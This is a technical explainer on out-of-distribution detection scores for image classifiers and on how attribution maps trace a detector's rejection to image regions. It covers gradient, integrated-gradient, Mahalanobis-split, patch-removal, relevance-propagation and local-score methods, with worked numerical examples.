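# Spatial attribution maps for out-of-distribution decisions, and whether they show that models use the right reasons

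## What is an out-of-distribution decision, and what would a map of it show?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of the classes it has learned, even if the picture belongs to none of them. Engineers therefore often add a detector that flags unfamiliar images, so that nobody relies on the classifier's answer for them. A spatial attribution map is an overlay that gives each region of an image a number, meant to measure how much that region contributed to an output. When the output is the detector's decision to flag an image, the map is supposed to show which parts of the image caused that decision.

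Photographs of skin lesions are a simple case, because clinicians sometimes draw on the skin beside a mole. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign lesions on about 25,000 photographs free of ink, rulers and colour charts. They then tested whether detectors could pick out 2,358 photographs with ink on the skin. Flagging such photographs is useful in practice because a melanoma classifier has raised false alarms over benign moles with markings next to them, according to earlier findings cited in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*. In Anthony and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on lesions with purple ink.

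The clean photographs in this example are in-distribution (ID), meaning they resemble the training data, and the inked ones are OOD. The ink causes a covariate shift, in which the picture looks different but the lesion is still malignant or benign. A semantic shift introduces a class that the training set never contained, such as a burn or a dog. The two shifts often occur together in test collections. An image of an unknown class may also come from a different camera or have a different style, and a detector can then reject it because of the style alone.

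### From a score to a rejection

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that most detectors reduce an image to a single number, the OOD score, and reject the image when that score reaches a threshold. In this report, a higher OOD score always means a more unusual image. Many papers use the opposite sign, but the choice doesn't affect how well a detector separates in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones.

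Developers usually set the threshold without any OOD images, since they cannot know in advance what will turn up. They commonly set it to accept 95% of ID images. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 clean photographs and places the threshold so that 950 of them score below it. If 60 out of 200 inked photographs also score below it, the detector misses 30% of them. This 30% is the FPR95, the false positive rate when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. An accepted OOD image counts as a false positive because the literature usually treats ID as the positive class. The other standard measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

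### Five scores

A classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h(x)$, and its last layer turns those features into one number per class, the logit $f_c(x)$. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that sum to one: $p_c(x) = e^{f_c(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. An OOD score can use the features, the logits or the probabilities.

The oldest of the five scores here is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. With the sign turned round, it is

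$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c(x).$$

An image counts as unusual when even its most likely class gets a low probability. This test works better than one might expect, though the probabilities can be badly misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier gave its top digit an average probability of 91%.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the probability with the energy,

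$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)},$$

which is high when no class receives a large logit. Softmax discards this information. Adding 2 to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, while the energy falls by exactly 2. Liu and colleagues give a pair of images on which this matters, using a convolutional network (one that builds up its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels) trained on everyday objects. An ordinary training-like image and a photograph of a house number received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, almost a tie. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

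Two further scores ignore the logits and work with the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

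$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

It measures how far the image lies from the closest class centre, counting a step as large if training images rarely vary in that direction. The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features fail a statistical test of that assumption, and they dropped it. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z = h/\lVert h\rVert$, and use

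$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training image, with $k$ set to 50 in one of their experiments. An image is unusual if few training images lie near it.

The last score needs no training images of the ID classes, only their names. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image and its description similar vectors. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, compare the image with the sentence "this is a photo of a …" for each class name $i$, and write $s_i(x)$ for the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Their maximum concept matching (MCM) score, again with the sign reversed, is

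$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

The image is unusual when no class name stands out as the best match. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates close similarities, and Ming and colleagues mostly set it to 1.

None of these scores is best everywhere, and results for one kind of network may not carry over to another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Over eight sets of images from unknown classes, energy averaged an AUROC of 87.1% on a convolutional network and 70.8% on a vision transformer. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 74.0% on the convolutional network and 89.4% on the transformer.

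### How a vision transformer processes an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. A typical version divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts the 768 numbers in each patch (256 pixels in three colours) into a vector called a patch token. It adds a learned vector for each patch's position to preserve their order. It also puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence, the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image.

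The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest of the original models. Each layer begins with self-attention. For every token, the network calculates weights over all 197 tokens and adds a mixture of their information, in those proportions, to that token. A small network then processes each token separately. Because attention covers the whole picture, the token for a patch of clean skin can contain information about ink in the opposite corner after a single layer. After the last layer, the classifier computes the logits from the class token alone.

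OOD scores are computed from the same place. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) uses the last layer's class token to compute both a Mahalanobis distance and a softmax probability, and rejects an image if the distance is too large or the probability too low. The rejection therefore depends on one vector that has no position in the image, and the patches affect it only through many rounds of mixing. Making a map requires either tracing the score back to the patches or giving each patch its own score.

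### "Why dog?" is a different question from "why unfamiliar?"

Most attribution maps explain why a classifier predicted a particular class. For example, if a classifier trained on dogs but not foxes labels a photograph of a fox on a lawn "dog", a map of that prediction might highlight the ears and muzzle, which resemble a dog's. If an out-of-distribution detector rejects the photograph, those features are a poor explanation for the rejection, because they make the fox look like a known class.

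What a map of the rejection should highlight depends on the score. Under the maximum softmax probability, a region that resembles a cat raises the score, because it takes probability away from "dog". A region that raises every logit by the same amount leaves that score alone but lowers the energy. For a small change in the image, the change in energy is

$$dS_{\text{energy}} = -\sum_c p_c\, df_c,$$

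minus the average change in the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. When "dog" has nearly all the probability, this is almost exactly minus the change in the dog logit. The energy map is then close to a negative of the dog map, and it mostly shows which regions held the score down. With the two feature distances even this link disappears, since a feature can be far from its usual value without favouring any class.

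Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither family of scores measures what its users want. Scores based on logits measure whether the model is unsure which known label to assign. Scores based on features measure whether the image has unusual features, but a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a convolutional network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it had never needed to distinguish from cats. The Mahalanobis distance, a feature-based score, separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, where 50% is chance. A map of such a score can therefore show only what is unfamiliar by that score's measure.

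Researchers can make a map explain the rejection by changing the output it is computed from. *InFeR* (2025), a system for robots that navigate by camera, does this with Grad-CAM, which normally highlights the regions behind a network's prediction. InFeR applies Grad-CAM to an OOD score instead, which measures how far the network's internal description of the scene departs from a standard bell curve.

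### Location, dependence and reason

If the skin-lesion detector rejects a photograph and the map highlights the ink, a reader could interpret the highlighting in several ways, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest reading of the map is that it shows where the picture is unusual, in this case the inked region. We can check this against the training photographs, none of which contain ink. This reading would be true even if the detector had rejected the picture because of strange lighting and the ink had made no difference.

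A dependence claim is a claim about the detector, that the score was high because of what was in that region. Testing it requires changing the image. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), Harry Anthony and Konstantinos Kamnitsas manually removed artefacts from medical images and compared the model's predictions on the two versions. OOD scores can be compared in the same way. If removing the ink hardly changes the score, the claim is false. If the score drops but stays above the threshold, the score depended on the ink, but the rejection did not, or at least not on the ink alone.

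The reason claim is stronger, because it requires the detector to have responded to the right property of the region. Ink is a foreign mark, but it may also be dark, purple or sharp-edged. A detector that reacts to any dark patch would reject the inked photograph and pass the removal test, but it would also reject a clean photograph with dark hair across the lesion. The map could highlight the same region whether the detector reacted to a foreign mark or a dark patch, because it gives each region one number and doesn't show which property produced it. This is a practical concern, since Anthony and colleagues found that the colour of the ink affects how well many detectors catch it.

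People easily move from the first of these claims to the last when a map looks sensible. This confuses plausibility with faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. A map that highlights the ink is plausible whatever the detector did. If an odd shadow in an empty corner of the frame caused the score, a map that highlights that corner may be faithful even though it looks like a mistake.

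For that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the explanations look better when the model is right, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

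### Which differences should count

Even a faithful map does not settle whether a reason was right, because that depends on what the detector is for. Anthony and colleagues count ink as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers into one detector, instead counts a known class with a changed appearance as ID, because the classifier ought to cope with it. By that standard, a detector that rejects a benign mole because of a pen mark beside it has made an error, though the map would look the same under either convention.

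In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) describe a basic ambiguity in anomaly detection, which is that an attribute that matters to one operator can be irrelevant to another. In their method, operators name the attributes to ignore, and the system learns features that carry no information about them. They argue that operators usually can't list everything that should count but can list some things that shouldn't. With CLIP, the list of class names partly determines what counts. Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to those names rather than to CLIP's training data, so a fox is OOD for a list of dog breeds even if CLIP was trained on thousands of captioned fox images.

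For the fox on the lawn, the natural rule is that a new kind of animal makes a photograph out-of-distribution and the scenery doesn't matter, so the right reason to reject the photograph is the fox. A familiar lawn can make the photograph harder to reject, because it makes the picture as a whole resemble the training set. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents heat maps in which a pretrained network responds strongly to backgrounds in ID images and to similar backgrounds in OOD images, and gives this as a cause of missed detections. Those maps show where the network's features were active, so they do not establish how much the background changed the OOD score.

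The choice of what should count also affects how well a detector can work. Li and colleagues used images from the OOD test sets to find the feature directions that best separated them from ImageNet, then computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. This raised AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points across two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. For the transformers, irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the best result possible with those features. But on a vision transformer, the directions chosen for one collection of unknown objects made detection worse on collections of textures and of plants and animals.

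## How is a rejection score traced back to image patches?

An OOD detector rejects an image based on a single score. One way to map the rejection is to divide that score among the parts of the image. Most methods for doing this were developed to explain a classifier's class logits, and they need some changes before they can explain an OOD score.

### Gradients

The gradient of a score gives, for every pixel value, how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. The earlier formula for a small change in the energy score applies to each pixel, so a program that can already make gradient maps for individual classes can produce the energy score's map by averaging them, weighted by the softmax probabilities, and flipping the sign.

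Two scores can produce opposite maps from the same logits. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 90% and "cat" 10%, and slightly darkening one patch raises the dog logit by 0.01 and the cat logit by 0.05. The energy falls by 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.014, so the image counts as more familiar. The probability of "dog" also falls, by about 0.0036, so under the maximum softmax probability the image counts as less familiar. The two scores can disagree because, as Liu and colleagues show, the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit.

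Pixel gradients tend to be noisy, and Grad-CAM avoids some of the noise by working on the coarser grid of a convolutional network's last layer. *InFeR*, the robot navigation system, applies it to an OOD score $S$ in two steps. It averages the gradient of $S$ over all $n$ positions of each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

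$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Because of the zeros, the map leaves out any region that made the scene look more familiar. The averaging also dilutes features that respond in only a few places, which is a weakness because the unfamiliar thing is often a small object in an ordinary scene. Grad-CAM++, a variant that gives each position its own coefficient, produced better maps. InFeR tested the maps on 90 recorded robot runs that ended in a failure, with each frame divided into left, middle and right strips and the strips containing the cause marked by hand. Success on this test shows that the map finds the correct third of the picture, which is enough to steer a robot, but it doesn't show that the map picks out the right object.

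### Integrated gradients and the baseline image

A gradient describes the effect of a small change. Someone looking at a rejected photograph of a mole usually wants to know how much the ink contributed to the score as it stands, and that requires some idea of what the picture would be without ink. The method of integrated gradients gets this from a baseline image $x^0$. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

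$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\Big)\,d\alpha.$$

The contributions add up to $S(x) - S(x^0)$, so if the photograph scores 12 and the baseline scores 2, the map divides 10 points among the pixels. Input times gradient takes less computation. It uses only the gradient at the actual image, and its contributions need not add up to any particular value.

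A black image, a common baseline for explaining a class, is a poor baseline for explaining a rejection because it is probably out-of-distribution too. InFeR includes blacked-out camera frames among the failures it has to detect. If the black image scores 12, the same as the photograph, the contributions sum to zero, and the map cannot explain why the photograph scored higher than a normal one.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give an example of checking a baseline in *Matryoshka Attribution*. To explain why a vision transformer gave a photograph of a dog and a cat a higher logit for a dog breed than for a cat breed, they used a baseline in which each patch was replaced with its average colour. They confirmed that this blocky picture favoured neither animal by more than 0.01 logits. For a rejection, the equivalent check is to compute the baseline's OOD score, because the detector could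 easily reject a picture made of flat squares too.

Researchers who study machine faults choose the baseline by a stricter rule. *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) uses the training example nearest to the anomaly among those the detector classifies as normal with high confidence. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, add a clustering step so that every normal mode of operation supplies some candidate baselines. They also show that the choice of baseline can completely change the explanation. In their illustration, an anomaly with two measurements lies equally far from two groups of normal points. A baseline from one group attributes the anomaly entirely to the first measurement, while a baseline from the other attributes it entirely to the second. They regard both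 explanations as valid.

This rule is harder to apply to photographs. The nearest clean photograph of a lesion shows a different mole, so the map would mix the effect of the ink with the differences between the two moles. The images halfway between the two photographs would look like double exposures, and the detector may give them higher rejection scores than either photograph.

Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, argue that integrated gradients and related methods do not explain anomalies. They consider a model that predicts a quantity such as a building's energy use, where the anomaly is the gap between the prediction and the meter reading. Because the reading is a fixed number, the gap has the same gradient as the prediction, and the explanation is the same whether the reading matched the prediction or was far off. This objection does not apply to an OOD score, which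 depends on the image alone, but it does apply to a map of the "dog" logit, which is computed without the detector. Idé and Abe also object that the baseline is arbitrary, which is a problem for OOD scores too. They instead find the correction to each input that would make the observation most likely, so the reference point comes from the model.

### An exact split of the Mahalanobis distance

For one kind of score, simple algebra is enough. Suppose a detector represents an image by the average of its $N$ patch tokens, $g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$, and uses the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, $S = (g-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(g-\mu)$. Since $g - \mu$ is the average of all the differences $p_i - \mu$, we can put that average in place of the first factor:

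$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,(p_i-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(g-\mu).$$

Each term is one patch's contribution. It is large if the patch deviates from the mean in the same direction as the whole image, and negative if the patch deviates in the opposite direction, which pulls the average back towards normal.

Suppose an image has four patches with two-number tokens A = (4, 0), B = (0, 0), C = (0, 2) and D = (0, −2). If the training mean is zero and the covariance matrix is the identity, the score is the squared length of the average token. The average is (1, 0), so the score is 1. Patch A contributes ¼ × 4 × 1 = 1, and the other three contribute 0. The patches' squared distances from the mean, however, are 16, 0, 4 and 4. C and D are unusual, but they cancel in the average. A local score map, which assigns each patch its own squared distance, would highlight them even though they added nothing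 to the image's score.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, derived the same kind of split for the variables in a table of data. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that shares a payoff by averaging how much each player adds when joining every possible group of the others. This is normally very slow to compute because there are so many groups, but they proved that for a squared Mahalanobis distance it reduces to a short formula if absent variables take their mean value. Their argument also applies to patches if absent patches take the value $\mu$. Integrated gradients gives the same split when the baseline sets every patch token to $\mu$. Input times gradient gives each patch exactly twice its contribution, because the slope of a squared distance at the end of the path from baseline to input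 is twice its average along the path.

The split works only if the detector averages features over the patches. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) averages the feature maps of convolutional networks for medical images and measures the distance to the nearest class centre, so the formula applies with that centre as $\mu$. It does not apply to OODformer, which uses the class token, or to the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, which scales the image vector to length one and so involves all the patches at once.

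Even where the formula is exact, it divides the score among the last layer's tokens, each of which already contains information from the rest of the image. *SAP-ViT* (2026), a medical image classifier that combines weighted patches into its prediction, addresses this with a separate module that compares each output patch with all the input patches and builds a map from the matches. The paper describes this map as approximate, with no guarantee that it recovers each patch's true causal contribution.

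### Removing a patch instead

Another way to measure a patch's contribution is to remove it and see how the score changes. In the example, dropping C leaves an average of (4/3, −2/3) and raises the score to 20/9, or about 2.22. The score more than doubles, even though the split gave C a contribution of zero, because C no longer cancels D. This doesn't contradict the split, which describes how the present score is made up, because removal gives the score of a different image. The result also depends on how C is removed. Replacing it with the mean value, instead of dropping it from the average, raises the score only to 1.25.

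Jin, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic-Deviation—Anchored Multi-Branch Fusion for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, use removal to find wood, metal and other foreign objects in images of coal on a conveyor belt. They average the patch tokens of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and compute the ordinary, unsquared Mahalanobis distance $D(g)$. For each patch they then calculate the average without it and record how much the distance changes:

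$$g_{-i} = \frac{N g - p_i}{N-1}, \qquad c_i = \lvert D(g) - D(g_{-i})\rvert.$$

The formula uses the finished tokens, so the network runs only once per image and the removed patch has already influenced the tokens that remain. The measures give the following values for the four patches above.

| Patch | Token | Own squared distance | Contribution in the exact split | Squared score without the patch | Change in unsquared distance, $c_i$ |
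|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.33 |
| C | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 2.22 | 0.49 |
| D | (0, −2) | 4 | 0 | 2.22 | 0.49 |

Patch B lies exactly at the training mean but still gets 0.33, because dropping an ordinary patch gives the others more weight. The absolute value also hides that removing B, C or D makes the image look more unusual. In an image with hundreds of patches, none of them extreme, removing patch $i$ lowers the squared score by roughly $2(a_i - S/N)$, where $a_i$ is the patch's contribution in the exact split and $S/N$ is the average contribution. The map then shows each contribution's distance from the average, so a patch that contributes nothing is as bright as one that contributes twice the average.

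The map still locates objects well. Jin and colleagues built their statistics from 2,490 normal images and tested on 1,754 other images, about half of which contained a foreign object. On its own, the removal map gave a random foreign-object pixel a higher value than a random normal pixel 94.1% of the time. Multiplying it by two local maps raised this to 98.2%. To judge whether an image contains a foreign object, the full system adds up a class-token distance, a texture score from a convolutional network and the peak of the combined map. It doesn't use the distance of the averaged tokens, so these figures support a claim about location but don't show what the final decision depended on.

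One failure that Jin and colleagues describe fits the algebra. An image contained a metal object and a wooden one, the removal map concentrated on the metal object, and the system missed the wooden one. In the exact split, a patch contributes to the score only to the extent that it deviates in the same direction as the whole image. A very unusual object can largely determine that direction, so a less unusual object that deviates in a different direction gets little credit.

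### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the network's output backward one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one contributed. LRP usually starts from a class logit. A distance-based detector has no such logit, so LRP needs a propagation rule for the detector's last steps.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) derived such rules with deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each layer by a Taylor expansion around a chosen point and takes the shares from the expansion's terms. They rewrote several kinds of anomaly detector as a sequence of up to three stages: a network that extracts features, a layer that computes distances, and a layer that pools them into one score.

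Pooling matters for detectors that compare an image with many training examples $x_j$. One common type combines the squared distances into a soft minimum,

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_j e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2},$$

in which the nearest examples count most. To share out this score, the rule finds a set of distances for which the output would be zero, and takes the gradient there. It multiplies that gradient by the gap between each actual distance and its value at that point.

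The rule for the distance layer is simpler. A squared distance is a sum over features, so each feature receives its own squared deviation:

$$R_j = c\,(a_j - \mu_j)^2,$$

where $c$ carries over the share from the pooling layer. These amounts are never negative. To use the rule for a Mahalanobis distance, one first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in the training data, which turns the distance into an ordinary sum of squares. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with the features of a convolutional network. From there, standard LRP carries the relevance down to the pixels, as long as the transformed features are centred on zero.

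In the four-patch example, the average is (1, 0), so the first feature gets a relevance of 1 and the second gets 0. The averaging step then divides the 1 among the patches in proportion to their first coordinates, which are 4, 0, 0 and 0. All of it goes to patch A, just as in the exact split. The results match in general because the share of patch $i$ in feature $j$ is $\frac{p_{ij}}{N g_j} \times g_j^2 = \frac{1}{N}p_{ij}g_j$, and summing over the features gives the earlier formula. For averaged tokens, the methods therefore give the same result at the last step, and any difference between their maps comes from the layers below.

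### What transformers add

Those lower layers are harder to trace in a transformer than in a convolutional network, because attention weights depend on the image, while convolution weights stay fixed after training. An ink mark can change the class token both by adding information and by changing the attention weights on the other patches.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, uses only the attention weights. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the class token. If the class token takes 30% of its mixture from one token, and that token took half of its mixture from a patch of ink one layer earlier, the ink gets 15% through this path. Attention weights have artefacts, but a more basic problem is that the calculation doesn't use any of the model's outputs. Rollout produces the same map for the "dog" logit,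 the energy and the Mahalanobis distance, so it can't explain a rejection in particular.

Chefer and colleagues (2021) made the maps specific to a class by weighting the attention with the gradients of that class's logit. AttnLRP (2024) instead extends relevance propagation with rules for the softmax inside the attention layers. Both methods explain logits. To explain an OOD score, the method of Chefer and colleagues only needs the gradient of that score in place of the logit's. AttnLRP needs an additional rule for the step from the features or logits to the score. The distance rule of Kauffmann and colleagues can provide this for a Mahalanobis distance. The energy is harder to attribute because part of it does not depend on the image. If a classifier with 1,000 classes outputs a logit of zero for every class, the energy is −log 1000, or about −6.9, and the user has to decide whether to distribute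 that amount across the patches too.

A newer method, *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), tries to make attribution maps for transformers finer and more stable. It writes every layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear operation that depends on the input and $B$ is a constant. By the product rule, the gradient of such a layer is the sum of $L(X)$ and a term that arises because $L(X)$ changes with the input. DAVE keeps $L(X)$ and discards the other term.

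A layer with one number as input shows why. Let $F(x) = w(x)\,x$ with the weight $w(x) = 2 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The output is always within half a percent of $2x$, so the layer effectively doubles its input. But its slope is $w(x) + w'(x)\,x$, which swings between about −8 and 12 near $x = 1$ because the ripple in the weight is tiny but very steep. An ordinary gradient map would mostly show the ripple, while DAVE would give a value close to 2.

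DAVE repeats the calculation on 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates the results back and averages them to remove the grid patterns that the patches leave in the map. It then multiplies the average by the image. Wróbel and colleagues tested how often the strongest point of the map fell on the right object. On DeiT-III, a later version of the vision transformer, it did so 65.8% of the time with DAVE, against 53.8% with the best earlier method. On the original vision transformer, DAVE's lead was under two percentage points, and the maps of Chefer and colleagues put a larger share of their total inside the object's bounding box, 80.8% against 78.6% for DAVE.

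All of these tests used maps of the predicted class. Wróbel and colleagues assume that the network outputs a single logit, and an OOD score is also a single number, so an extension to OOD scores looks possible. A squared Mahalanobis distance has the right form, because it is the product of $(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}$ and $(h-\mu)$. Holding the first factor fixed, as DAVE would, gives half the gradient, and if the tokens are averaged, it again gives the exact split. For the energy, we could hold the softmax probabilities fixed and explain $-\sum_c p_c f_c$.

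The rotated copies are a more serious problem. Wróbel and colleagues allow rotations of up to 20 degrees because these barely change the class probabilities. Rotation may change an OOD detector's score more, because it can leave blank corners in a photograph, which the detector might flag.

### NERO: a detector built from relevance

Some researchers instead use attribution to detect unfamiliar images. *GAIA* (2023) checks attribution gradients for abnormal patterns. *NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the relevance of individual neurons, on the idea that a familiar image should activate the usual neurons and the model should rely on them in the usual proportions.

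NERO takes the activations $a_j$ of the layer just before the classifier's output and applies the basic LRP rule to them,

$$r_j(x) = \sum_c \frac{a_j w_{jc}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kc}}\,\hat{y}_c,$$

where $w_{jc}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to class $c$, the denominator is the total input to that class, including its bias, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's prediction for it. Chhetri and colleagues compress the resulting list of relevances $r(x)$ with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions that vary most, and calculate the average $\mu_c$ for each training class. The OOD score of a new image is

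$$S_{\text{NERO}}(x) = \Big(\min_c \lVert P r(x) - \mu_c\rVert + \lambda\,\lvert r_\beta(x)\rvert\Big)\sum_{j \in B_k}\lvert \hat{h}_j(x)\rvert.$$

$P$ is the compression, $r_\beta$ is the relevance assigned to the biases, and $\lambda$ puts the two terms on a similar scale. The last factor is the sum of the normalised activations of the $k$ least relevant neurons. Chhetri and colleagues include it because they expect unfamiliar content to leave traces in neurons that matter little for the known classes.

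The formula leaves the value of $\hat{y}_c$ unclear. If it were the logit, it would cancel with the denominator. A neuron's relevance would then be its activation times a constant, and the bias term would be the same for every image. Chhetri and colleagues report that the bias term separates familiar from unfamiliar images well, so their calculation presumably starts from something else, such as the class probabilities or the top class alone.

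NERO was tested on two sets of endoscopy images of the digestive tract. Kvasir-v2 has 8,000 images in eight classes. Three classes of healthy landmarks were in-distribution, and the other five, which show abnormalities, were out-of-distribution. GastroVision has another 8,000 images in 27 classes, of which 11 normal classes were in-distribution and the rest were out-of-distribution. Both tests used a convolutional network and DeiT, a vision transformer whose class token supplied the activations.

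With DeiT on Kvasir-v2, NERO had the lowest FPR95 of the eleven methods compared (19.0%, against 21.9% for the Mahalanobis distance), but its AUROC was lower than that of the Mahalanobis distance (92.7% against 94.5%). On GastroVision, NERO was best on both measures, with an AUROC of 82.0% against 77.0% for the next best method. Its FPR95 was still 76.7%, so at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, it would miss about three quarters of the out-of-distribution images.

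Chhetri and colleagues present NERO as explainable and support this with example maps comparing healthy and abnormal classes. They paired the pylorus (the outlet of the stomach) with polyps, and the Z-line (where the oesophagus meets the stomach) with ulcerative colitis. For each healthy class, they took the four most relevant neurons and used a variant of LRP to show which parts of the image those neurons responded to. The healthy images produced concentrated bright areas around the landmarks, while the abnormal ones produced weaker, more scattered patterns.

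These maps establish very little about why NERO rejected the abnormal images. They show the four neurons that matter most for recognising a healthy class, whereas the score depends on the distance between whole relevance patterns, on the biases, and on the neurons that matter least. A polyp could leave the four maps dim even if something else raised the score. Chhetri and colleagues also did not change any region of an image to see whether the score changed. Because the score is a function of the activations, one could make a more direct map by tracing the score's gradient back to the image.

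## How can each region of an image be scored separately?

A detector can also give each region of an image its own OOD score and display the scores as a map. The bright regions of this local score map directly show where the image looks unusual by the detector's own measure. But the map explains a rejection only if the detector used those local scores to reach its decision. The detector in the earlier four-patch example scored only the average of the patches, so a local map would have been misleading. If it had rejected every image with an unusual patch, the same map would have explained the rejection correctly.

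### Comparing patches with normal ones

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduces PatchCore, a detector for factories that have many photographs of good products but cannot predict what every defect will look like. PatchCore passes each normal image through a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and takes features from the middle layers, since the last layer is coarser and more closely tied to the ImageNet classes. It averages these features over neighbourhoods of three by three positions, so that each vector describes a patch and a little of its surroundings, and stores the vectors in a memory bank $M$. To save time, it keeps only a fraction of them, sometimes 1%. It chooses them one by one, each time adding the vector farthest from those already chosen, so that rare but normal patches stay in the memory.

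For a new image, PatchCore measures the distance from each patch $p_i$ to the nearest stored patch. The image's score is the largest of these distances, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$d_i = \min_{m \in M} \lVert p_i - m\rVert, \qquad S = w\,\max_i d_i.$$

The weight is higher if the stored patch nearest to the image's most unusual patch is itself rare. To make the map, PatchCore puts each distance $d_i$ at its patch's position in a grid, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and blurs it slightly.

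The map is therefore closely tied to the decision, which depends on the map's highest point. Suppose a metal part has two scratches with distances of 9 and 8, the threshold is 5, and the weight is always 1. Repairing the first scratch lowers the score to 8, while repairing the second leaves it at 9. The score depended only on the first scratch, but either one was enough for a rejection, and the map correctly shows both above the threshold. However, the blur can push a narrow peak below a wider but weaker one, so the brightest spot on the displayed map is not always the patch that determined the score.

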